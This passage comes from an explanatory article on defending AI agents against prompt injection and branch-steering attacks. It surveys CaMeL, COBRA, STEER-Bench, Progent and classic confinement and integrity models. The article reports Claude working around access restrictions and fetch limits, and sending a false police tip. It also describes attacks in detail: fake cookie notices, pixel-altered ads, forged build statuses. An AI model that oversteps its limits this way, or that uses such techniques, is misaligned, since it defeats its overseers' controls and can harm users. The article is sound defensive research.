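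The exclusion seems reasonable as a definition. But it means the 0% attack success rates that Jacob and colleagues report cover only planted instructions, so a designer needs some other defence against false values.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that completed few of Trident's office tasks, goes further than typed fields, because its privileged model reads no untrusted data at all before it finishes planning. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe how it works:

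1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a complete program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs information from untrusted data, the interpreter gives the data to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. Before a tool runs, the interpreter can apply a policy. It tags each value with its origin and with who may read it, and the policy can block a call because of those tags.

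For the merge task, the program might look like this:

```
passed = ask(build_record, "Did the tests pass?", true_or_false)
if passed:
    merge(change)
else:
    notify(author)
```

This design provides control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps in the program, under the conditions written there. A command planted in the log can't add a step that deletes a branch. But an attacker who makes `passed` true still gets the merge. Foerster and colleagues introduced the term "branch steering" for this kind of attack.

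A CaMeL policy could forbid merging whenever the decision depends on untrusted data. That would stop the attack, but it would also block every legitimate merge, because the agent has no other way to know whether the tests passed. FIDES can instead endorse the one-bit answer, which allows legitimate merges but still permits the attack.

A plan's exposure depends partly on how often it branches. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, where the tools return structured data. About 79% of those branches depended only on values within the plan, so on average fewer than one branch per plan needed a check while the program ran. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, the researchers' best plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches.

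How much choice an attacker has depends on both the number of branches and their arrangement. If 40 two-way branches were nested in one tree, there would be 41 routes through the plan, and choosing one would take about 5.4 bits. If the branches came one after another, there could be about a trillion routes, or 40 bits. In both cases, every route would consist only of steps the privileged model had written.

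### A fake cookie notice

Agents that use a screen need many branches because the planner can't see what will appear on it. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents and called the result CaMeL-NOVA. Its plans repeatedly have a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A second model call compares the description with an expected condition, such as a visible cookie notice, and returns essentially a yes or a no. The interpreter then takes the matching branch.

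Because so many websites show cookie notices, the plans routinely include a step that finds and closes them. Foerster and colleagues exploited this step with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The vision model identified it as a real one and returned its position, the interpreter clicked there, and the agent landed on the attacker's website. The planner's program received only a few incorrect values about what was on the screen. The attacker needed to know little about the user's task, since almost any web task could include this step.

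The researchers tried two defences. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure. This caught the fake notice in simple image advertisements, because the structure still labelled them as advertisements. It failed for interactive advertisements, which the attacker could relabel as cookie notices.

The second defence had independent models check the vision model's answer. These models had trouble distinguishing fake cookie notices from real ones without also interfering with legitimate tasks. In another attack, the researchers slightly changed the pixels of an advertisement, which caused the vision model to return plausible but wrong coordinates. The attack got past the checking models even at a high-security setting that produced many false alarms. Extra checks are of limited use here because the attacker partly controls each checker's input.

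A fixed plan still makes some attacks much harder. An attacker can redirect a browser through a cookie notice with a single false observation, but stealing money through a planned bank transfer may take several, which have to fit that plan. But the protection lowers performance. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, CaMeL-NOVA retained at most 57% of a frontier model's performance, even with five attempts per task.

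Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies, because applying a policy requires knowing what an action means. A tool called "send email" has a clear meaning, but a click may open a preview or submit a payment, depending on what is under the pointer.

### What STEER-Bench measured

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark for these attacks. Its 101 tasks cover nine domains and include bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to a patient's medication dose. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the environment's records showed the harmful outcome defined for that task.

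They ran each of 74 attack configurations once on each of two existing designs, a ReAct agent and CaMeL-NOVA. In a ReAct agent, a single model repeatedly looks at the screen, reasons and acts, with no separation between planning and reading. The attacks succeeded 67 times (90.5%) against the ReAct agent and 65 times (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan in advance made almost no difference to these attacks.

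The next table gives the success rates by type of attack.

| What the attacker tries to do | CaMeL-NOVA | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a value, such as an amount, in an otherwise authorized request | 96% | 96% |
| Send an otherwise valid request to the wrong destination | 88% | 92% |
| Move an operation between web requests and tool calls | 89% | 100% |
| Supply a value that should come from the user or another authorized source | 100% | 100% |
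| Introduce an action that is not in the plan | 89% | 89% |
| Use a permission left over from an earlier branch | 40% | 40% |
| Break a limit inside four nested branches | 100% | 100% |

Many of these attacks change an amount or a destination rather than the answer to a yes-or-no question. The overall rates therefore don't measure how often a single false boolean would succeed. More broadly, they are good evidence that an agent with a trustworthy plan can still do harm if the values in it are false.

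The 89% figure for actions outside the plan is surprising because CaMeL-NOVA is supposed to make such actions impossible. A likely explanation is that clicks are ambiguous. The plan may include a click on a certain button, and the interpreter carries it out as written, but the click causes an operation that isn't in the plan.

Both agents read the screen with the same small, 7-billion-parameter vision model. A stronger model might be harder to fool, although the altered pixels got past checks by larger models in the earlier study. None of the tasks involves a forged build result. Forging one should be easier in one respect, since the agent reads the status directly and the attacker doesn't have to fool a vision model.

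### Limits attached to each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues also designed a defence, COBRA. Like CaMeL-NOVA, it fixes a branching plan in advance, but it also limits what the agent may do in each branch:

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary software lists the plan's branches and the variable that each one depends on.
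3. The privileged model attaches limits to every branch, such as which sites and tools the agent may use there and which values it may send.
4. While the plan runs, the quarantined model answers each question in a declared type, such as a number for a price, or reports that the information isn't visible.
5. Ordinary software evaluates the condition, selects the branch and activates its limits, together with those of any branch around it. When the agent leaves the branch, the permissions that came with it lapse.
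6. Two proxies, which are programs between the agent and the outside world, check every web request and tool call against the active limits and refuse anything that breaks them.

If the active branch permits a payment of $40, for example, the proxy blocks a request to pay $80, whatever was on the screen the quarantined model processed. The proxy inspects the request itself, so it doesn't have to interpret clicks.

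The full benchmark has 199 attack cases, including some that only make sense for COBRA, and none of the 199 succeeded. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of them succeeded. Without an attack, COBRA retained 97% of its usefulness. In 4 of 138 such runs, limits combined from nested branches blocked a legitimate action.

The 97% understates how much COBRA reduces performance compared with an agent that can look at the screen before it plans. On 361 everyday computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as a ReAct agent but only 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. Most of the drop probably comes from having to plan without seeing the screen.

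COBRA can limit an agent to particular operations on a website only if it has an approved description of them. Otherwise, it can only restrict the agent to that site. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on WASP, an older benchmark of web attacks. In one case, a user wants to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for hosting code, and the attacker tries to make the agent add a key that gives access to a code repository. All 14 attacks like this one, which stay on the permitted site, succeeded under site-level limits, but none did when COBRA had a description of the site's operations. Websites rarely publish such descriptions, so the researchers built a tool that drafts them. Its drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks.

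A language model also writes the limits, and it can get them wrong. The researchers worked out the correct limits by hand for 30 cases and compared them with COBRA's. In 28 cases, COBRA's limits gave the right decision on every check. In one they were too strict, and in another they allowed an operation the user had not authorized.

### What branch limits leave open

In the merge task, COBRA could limit the "success" branch to merging one particular change into one particular project. An attacker couldn't use that branch to merge something else or delete a file. But if the "success" status is wrong, the agent still merges the stranger's change, because the limits permit it. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that checking each request "does not independently establish the truth of a branch condition".

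As a partial remedy, COBRA's planner is supposed to ask the user before it commits to a plan if the user's permission depends on a condition that the agent can establish only from untrusted data. The planner asked in 20 of 22 test cases where the request left out necessary information. For instance, when told to send an order to the customer's saved address, it asked the user for the address instead of trusting the stored record.

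The researchers then simulated the user's answers on 11 such tasks. When the user supplied the missing value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks in the runs without an attack. When the user told it to rely on the stored record, it stopped safely every time and completed none. No attack succeeded in either case, but in the second case this was because COBRA stopped before finishing the tasks.

The instruction "Merge if the tests pass" would probably cause the same difficulty. A user who checks the tests personally is making the decision meant for the agent. If the user instead tells the agent to trust the build service, either the agent stops or the original weakness returns. Zingrillo and colleagues note that their experiment covered missing values and does not establish that COBRA can reliably verify factual conditions.

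Securing the build service may be a better solution. If the project runs tests that the stranger can't edit, on a machine that the stranger's code can't tamper with, the resulting status is much more trustworthy and the plan can reasonably depend on it. This works for test results because the project can control how they are produced, but it doesn't work for a shop's prices or a customer's email, which the agent can only read.

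COBRA also doesn't count operations. A branch that permits a $40 payment permits it each time the plan reaches that step, so a plan that retries failed payments could pay twice if the first payment succeeded but its confirmation was lost. COBRA reports errors and timeouts to the plan in the same way, and the researchers did not test whether a fallback step can duplicate an operation. An attacker who could suppress or falsify confirmations might cause this deliberately. In the running example, a stranger whose code fails at random could make an agent rebuild the same change repeatedly at the project's expense. Ordinary software can contain this by limiting the number of attempts, without knowing whether any of the failures were genuine.

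Some harmful effects never appear in the requests COBRA checks. A shop's checkout request may contain only item numbers, so the agent has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false one. A malicious tool server can also accept a permitted call and then do something else. This happened in 13 of the 1,223 cases in another benchmark the researchers used. In those cases, the honest and malicious calls were identical.

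### How agents react to "access denied"

A refusal such as "access denied" is also a machine signal with a fixed meaning. The safe response is often to stop and tell the user, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude did the latter without anyone attacking it. The cases arose in Anthropic's own tests and everyday use, and the company judged their real-world impact to be minimal. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude "works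 around a restriction instead of stopping".

"Most" refers to the behaviours that Anthropic chose to report, so it doesn't indicate how often Claude reacts to a refusal this way. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website while doing its assigned task, which was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. No refusal seems to have prompted the tip, so it isn't evidence of this reaction either. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

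These cases suggest a form of branch steering that no published experiment appears to have tested. An attacker who controls a server could refuse an agent's normal request so that the agent tries a less safe route, perhaps through an outside service that the attacker also controls. The refusal would be a valid status with no instruction in it. Unlike the merge task, this attack wouldn't require the plan to contain a harmful step beforehand, because the agent would come up with one itself.

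A plan fixed in advance would help here. Under CaMeL or COBRA, an agent that meets a refusal can't improvise, because the interpreter runs only what the privileged model wrote before the task began. The agent would stop unless the plan already included a way around the refusal. But planners write many such fallbacks, because an agent that can't see ahead needs them to finish its work.

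## Can an agent be fully confined from the signals it reads?

No design can fully confine an agent from a signal it has to act on, because whoever controls the signal can change what the agent does by changing the signal. Designers can still verify where a signal came from and limit what the agent may do in response, which often prevents more harm than removing a few more bits from the signal.

### The customer, the service and the bill

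In Lampson's 1973 confinement problem, a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program's owner needs to see the bill but must not see the data.

The simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids the service from calling any other program. Lampson thought this rule would work but would be impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. For example, an attempt to open a file may fail if another program is using it, and the failure reveals one bit.

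The alternative is masking, in which the customer determines everything the service sends through any channel the service's owner can observe. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. Even this could leak a bit of information if the service can refuse after seeing the data. For effects such as running time, the operating system would have to hold the service to a schedule set by the customer, perhaps by slowing it down. Because that can be inefficient, Lampson suggests limiting the capacity of the remaining channels instead when the customer can accept some leakage.

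Masking doesn't work for an agent that reads a build result, because the user would have to determine the result in advance. A user who already knew whether the tests would pass would have no reason to run them.

Lampson mentions that a service can also injure its customer by doing its job wrong. The only general technical solution is to certify the program, but the wrong output at least leaves the customer with evidence. A false build status is more like this injury than like a leak.

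### Noninterference

Researchers at SRI, an American research institute, developed a stricter definition of confinement called noninterference, which holds when nothing one part of a system does can influence what another part sees. To protect secrets, secret inputs must never change public outputs, while the integrity form requires that untrusted inputs never change trusted outputs.

For an agent without randomness, let f(t, u) be the trusted actions it takes when its trusted input is t and its untrusted input is u. Noninterference requires that

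f(t, u) = f(t, u′)

for every t and every pair of untrusted inputs u and u′.

Suppose t is the request to merge a change if the tests pass and otherwise notify the author, and a stranger controls the build status. The agent merges the change if the status is "success" and notifies the author if it is "failure". These actions differ, so the agent violates the condition. It could satisfy the condition only by ignoring the status, for example by merging every change, which would be more dangerous.

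Even if the build service were protected from tampering, the stranger could still determine the status by submitting code that passes or fails. Testing is meant to let the code determine the status, but noninterference forbids that influence just as it forbids a forged pass.

*AgentSecBench* uses a weaker definition that permits some influence. It compares the attacker's input with a harmless input that contains the same permitted information, and requires that the probability of a forbidden action differ by at most a small amount, ε. If the status is permitted information and the log is not, a designer can meet this requirement by hiding the log. But the definition never compares a false "success" with a true "failure", because their permitted information differs. An agent could therefore satisfy it with ε = 0 and still merge a bad change because of a false status.

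### A proof that covers language models

*The LLMbda Calculus* gives a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference for agents that write and run their own code. Its programming language tracks trust labels much as FIDES does.

A language model's output is random, so the theorem compares the probability of each trusted result under two versions of an untrusted log. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. This distance is at most the average of the probabilities that the program never finishes under each version. If the program always finishes, the log has no effect on the trusted results.

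The exception for unfinished programs matters because a failed security check also stops the program, so an outsider may be able to cause a stop. One stop reveals at most about one bit, but the researchers found that CaMeL restarts blocked programs from an ordinary loop outside the part that tracks labels. An attacker could use these retries to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

The merge task needs endorsement because the status otherwise makes the decision to merge untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted decision blocks the merge. Endorsement lets the merge go ahead, but the theorem then no longer limits the stranger's influence on the agent's actions. The researchers prove only that endorsement can't cause a leak of secrets.

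They also built an agent in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, the agent completed 75% of tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. The agent can include endorsements in its plan, but it writes the plan before reading any real data. When they removed the agent's ability to endorse, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Each figure comes from only 48 runs, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

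### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory faced a similar choice with a device called the Pump, which passes messages from a less secret computer system (Low) to a more secret one (High). *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) explains why a one-way link was not good enough. If High sends nothing back, Low can't tell whether a message arrived. If High acknowledges each message, a malicious program on High can leak secrets through the timing of the acknowledgements.

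In the basic example, High acknowledges each message after either one or two units of time. This channel's capacity is 0.694 bits per unit, the same as for an attacker who can make a build last either one or two minutes. Allowing longer delays as well raises the capacity to 1 bit per unit.

The Pump sits between the systems and works as follows:

1. It stores each message from Low in a buffer and acknowledges it directly, so Low doesn't normally have to wait for High.
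2. It forwards the messages to High and records how long High takes to acknowledge them.
3. It delays its own acknowledgements to Low by random amounts, whose average follows High's recent response times.

High can now affect the timing of an individual acknowledgement only when the buffer is full. To fill it, High has to respond slowly, which raises the average delay and slows further signalling. The random delays have no fixed maximum. If they had one, High could signal Low by waiting longer than the maximum, since such a delay could only be deliberate.

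Kang and Moskowitz estimate that this reduces the worst-case capacity from 1/O to 1/(nO), where O is the minimum time for an acknowledgement and n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. If an acknowledgement takes at least 10 milliseconds, the limit without these measures is 100 bits per second, and a buffer for 100 messages reduces it to 1 bit per second. In normal use, the Pump slows the link very little.

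They call the link "quasi-secure" and don't claim zero leakage. Even their limit isn't fully proved. For an attack in which High varies only the average delay, they judged that the limit still held but left out a full analysis because it was too complicated. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) continued the mathematical work by modelling the Pump as a communication system with feedback.

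The Pump works well because the exact moment an acknowledgement arrives matters little to an honest sender, so the designers could add noise to the timing without losing much. Noise does more harm when it affects the answer itself. Suppose the database in Moskowitz and Kang's voting example has 15 users, and the system adds noise by making each honest user reject updates at random. At a rejection rate of 10%, the covert channel carries at most 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest update takes almost five attempts on average. At 30%, the capacity falls to about 0.005 bits per attempt, and an honest update takes about 210 attempts.

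A build status has the same problem. Reversing it at random would weaken a stranger's control, but it would also make the agent merge bad changes and reject good ones. A project can limit how many builds a stranger may trigger in a day, which reduces how many bits the stranger can send. Each status would still arrive intact, though, and by the small message criterion even one bit may be too much.

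### Fewer bits, same harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how many bits of secret data can leak out does not necessarily limit the harm. An ordinary service program has no reason to choose the most damaging part of a customer's data. But if the service and its owner are both AI agents that can reason about what is worth knowing, the service can use its few bits to leak the most harmful fact. A single bit can reveal whether someone is likely to default on a loan or has a particular diagnosis.

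Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender does not act strategically.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough background knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

This is a conceptual argument without an experiment, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that earlier researchers already measured leaks by their value to an adversary. The logic is sound, since a bit is defined without reference to how much damage it can do. Extending the argument to incoming signals is an inference, and not all of its conditions carry over in the same form.

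The first condition fails whenever there is an attacker, because an attacker picks the most useful value. It can hold for accidental errors.

The second condition has to change because the agent is not the attacker's accomplice. The user's plan already gives the status a meaning, so the attacker doesn't need an accomplice and only has to know or guess that a success leads to a merge. Keeping the plan secret might help a little, but this plan is easy to guess, and anyone can read the workflow files of a public project on GitHub.

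The third condition offers no general protection for incoming signals. If a secret has no effect on what the service's owner sees, the owner learns nothing about it. But an incoming signal can still cause harm when an attacker has no control over it, because the harm comes from the action the agent takes in response. If a fault makes the build service report every build as a success, a stranger can't send even one bit through the status, yet the agent still merges the stranger's malicious change.

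Bits are therefore a worse measure of harm for incoming signals than for secrets. Suppose one agent files each error under one of 1,024 labels, while another decides whether to merge a change. An attacker may have 10 bits of influence over the filing agent and only 1 over the merging agent, but a wrong label wastes a few minutes, while a wrong merge can put malicious code into a release. A designer who ranked the two by bits would protect the filing agent first, even though the merging agent can do more harm.

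A limit on bits still helps when the harmful action requires specific details. Choosing an arbitrary ten-digit account number takes about 33 bits, so an attacker with 19 bits could specify only about 1 in 19,000 of them. The protection disappears if the attacker's account is already on a short list that the agent can choose from. Schroeder de Witt similarly allows that reducing capacity works as usual for secrets when the harm is spread over many bits.

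### The Biba model

Because the harm depends on the action, many designers check whether the data behind an action is trustworthy enough for it. The rule comes from Kenneth Biba, who set out several versions in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His model is the counterpart of an older military model that bars sensitive data from flowing to people without clearance. *SPA* applies Biba's rule to agents, saying that data of low integrity should not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs.

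The versions differ in how far they trust a program that reads bad data, as lecture slides from Purdue University explain. Each has an equivalent among agents:

- **Strict integrity** forbids a program to read data less trusted than itself. A privileged model that sees only the names of variables follows this rule.
- **The low-water mark** lets a program read such data but then lowers the program's own level to match. FIDES does this when it marks every call after an untrusted log as untrusted.
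- **The ring policy** lets a program read anything and keep its level, on the assumption that it handles bad input correctly. Anyone who runs an agent without a defence relies on this assumption, and tests of prompt injection have shown that it often fails.

In all of these versions, a program may not change data more trusted than itself. Under the low-water mark, an agent that reads a stranger's build record therefore loses the right to merge into the main branch. It can regain that right only through endorsement, so the Biba model leads to the same dilemma as noninterference.

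### Tests against attacks chosen beforehand

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues review defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. They treat these defences as applications of Biba's rule and other security principles from the 1970s, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which uses the same approach in its security tools for agents.

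Narisetty and colleagues mainly criticise the developers for testing these defences on static benchmarks, whose attacks existed before the defences did. Classifiers also did well in such tests until attackers adapted to them. The researchers have no evidence that the external checks would fail in the same way, but they argue that low attack success rates on a fixed list measure resistance only to that list.

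The warning is fair, but the summary overstates it by claiming that developers validated all these defences only on static benchmarks. The review notes that Progent's developers also tried attacks designed for their system and reported that about 0.5% to 4.2% of them succeeded.

Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves. Progent uses ordinary software to check each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, but a language model writes the list and may extend it during the task. Their attack targeted this model by presenting the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already approved. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and faced every AgentDojo attack on eight user tasks in each of three applications. They repeated the experiment three times, and the table gives the average attack success rates.

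| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack designed for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the attack designed for it did no better than the standard one. But the share of tasks completed under the standard attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

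This is weak evidence that Progent resists attackers who adapt. The attacker knew the defence but used a single template, which the researchers did not revise after failures. They suspect that the template's milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The three runs agreed closely, but they repeated the same tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on others. The Workspace results can't be used to compare the conditions, because the model ignored the attacks there even without a defence.

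Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether an attack that uses only permitted actions would get through. Results on STEER-Bench showed that such an attack can get through CaMeL-NOVA. Progent may have the same weakness, because it checks the names and arguments of tool calls but doesn't track where the argument values came from.

### Checking where a signal came from

A designer can require proof of a signal's source. A build service can add a digital signature to each record, so the agent's software can confirm that the service produced the record and nobody has altered it since. The signature should also cover the commit hash, or an attacker could reuse a genuine success record from an earlier version of the change.

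*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the programming language itself to enforce such a rule. Its example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The model writes a program for the task, and software checks the program before running it. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of the type "Trusted", and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. The check therefore rejects any program that tries to write an invented entry. If the agent starts a second agent, the same rules apply to the second, and the first can tighten them but not relax them.

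A similar type could ensure that a merge depends on a real record from the build service rather than a sentence in a log. This would guarantee only the source of the information. DBLP can contain a wrong entry, and the build service can accurately record exit code 0 from a test program that the stranger's code stopped early. A signature on a build record also doesn't make the log inside it safe to read, because the service signs whatever the stranger's code printed.

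Somebody also has to label each source correctly. Most designs treat the user's own words as trusted, but a user may paste in text from a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues report that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Asking a second source

An agent can also require two sources to agree before it acts. If an attacker could falsify each source's result 5% of the time, and the results were independent, both would be false only 0.25% of the time. But two build services that run the same code from a stranger are not independent, because code that stops the tests early on one will probably do so on the other. Extra checks of screenshots failed for a similar reason.

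A useful second source has to depend on something the attacker can't change, such as the project's own tests run on a protected machine. Confirming that the expected number of tests finished would also catch code that stops them early. Neither check would catch a flaw that no test covers, so a harmful change could still pass without any tampering.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Limits on an agent's actions can hold regardless of what it reads. If the agent's credentials allow it to merge into a test branch but not to publish a release, no status or log entry can make it publish one with those credentials. COBRA's branch limits apply the same idea to each step of a plan.

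These limits also hold against repeated attempts, because a fixed rule in ordinary software refuses a forbidden request however many times it is made. Repeated attacks on a model are more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

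*AgentSecBench* gives a formula for combining an input filter with a check on actions. The probability that the agent carries out a forbidden action is at most

r × (q × p + (1 − q) × δ)

Here q is the chance that the filter leaves the attacker's content visible, and p is the chance that the model then proposes the forbidden action. δ is the chance that the model proposes that action without seeing the content, and r is the chance that the final check misses it. If q is 10%, p is 50%, δ is 1% and r is 2%, the result is about 0.12%.

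The formula is correct, but r has to hold for the requests an attacker would choose. If the final check is a classifier that misses 2% of ordinary attacks, an attacker can search for requests in that 2%, and r could approach 100%. A fixed list of permitted actions leaves an attacker less to search for. The formula also covers only forbidden actions, so it doesn't apply to a permitted merge based on a false status.

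Limits on an agent's tools also don't protect people from misleading text the agent writes. If a planted log entry makes the agent write a wrong diagnosis, no tool call breaks a rule, and an engineer may act on the diagnosis.

### Approval before irreversible steps

Lampson observed that a program that does its job wrong leaves evidence, and a project can rely partly on this for actions it can undo. If the agent keeps the build record and the reason for each merge, a maintainer can later find a bad change and reverse it. This doesn't help once the agent has sent a payment, deleted the only copy of some data or published a secret key.

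A project can require human approval for those steps. Ordinary software has to enforce this, because a model that decides when to ask may read a planted log entry and conclude that somebody has already approved the step. Enforcement guarantees only that a person answered. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of frequent requests and that attackers can try to deceive the person too. Trident's results on office tasks also depended on how carefully the simulated user reviewed requests.

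Human approval works best when requests are rare and the person can check something the attacker didn't write. If the request shows only the agent's summary and a green "success", the person is relying on the same false status as the agent. A better request would show the exact action and the number of tests that ran, and link to the change.
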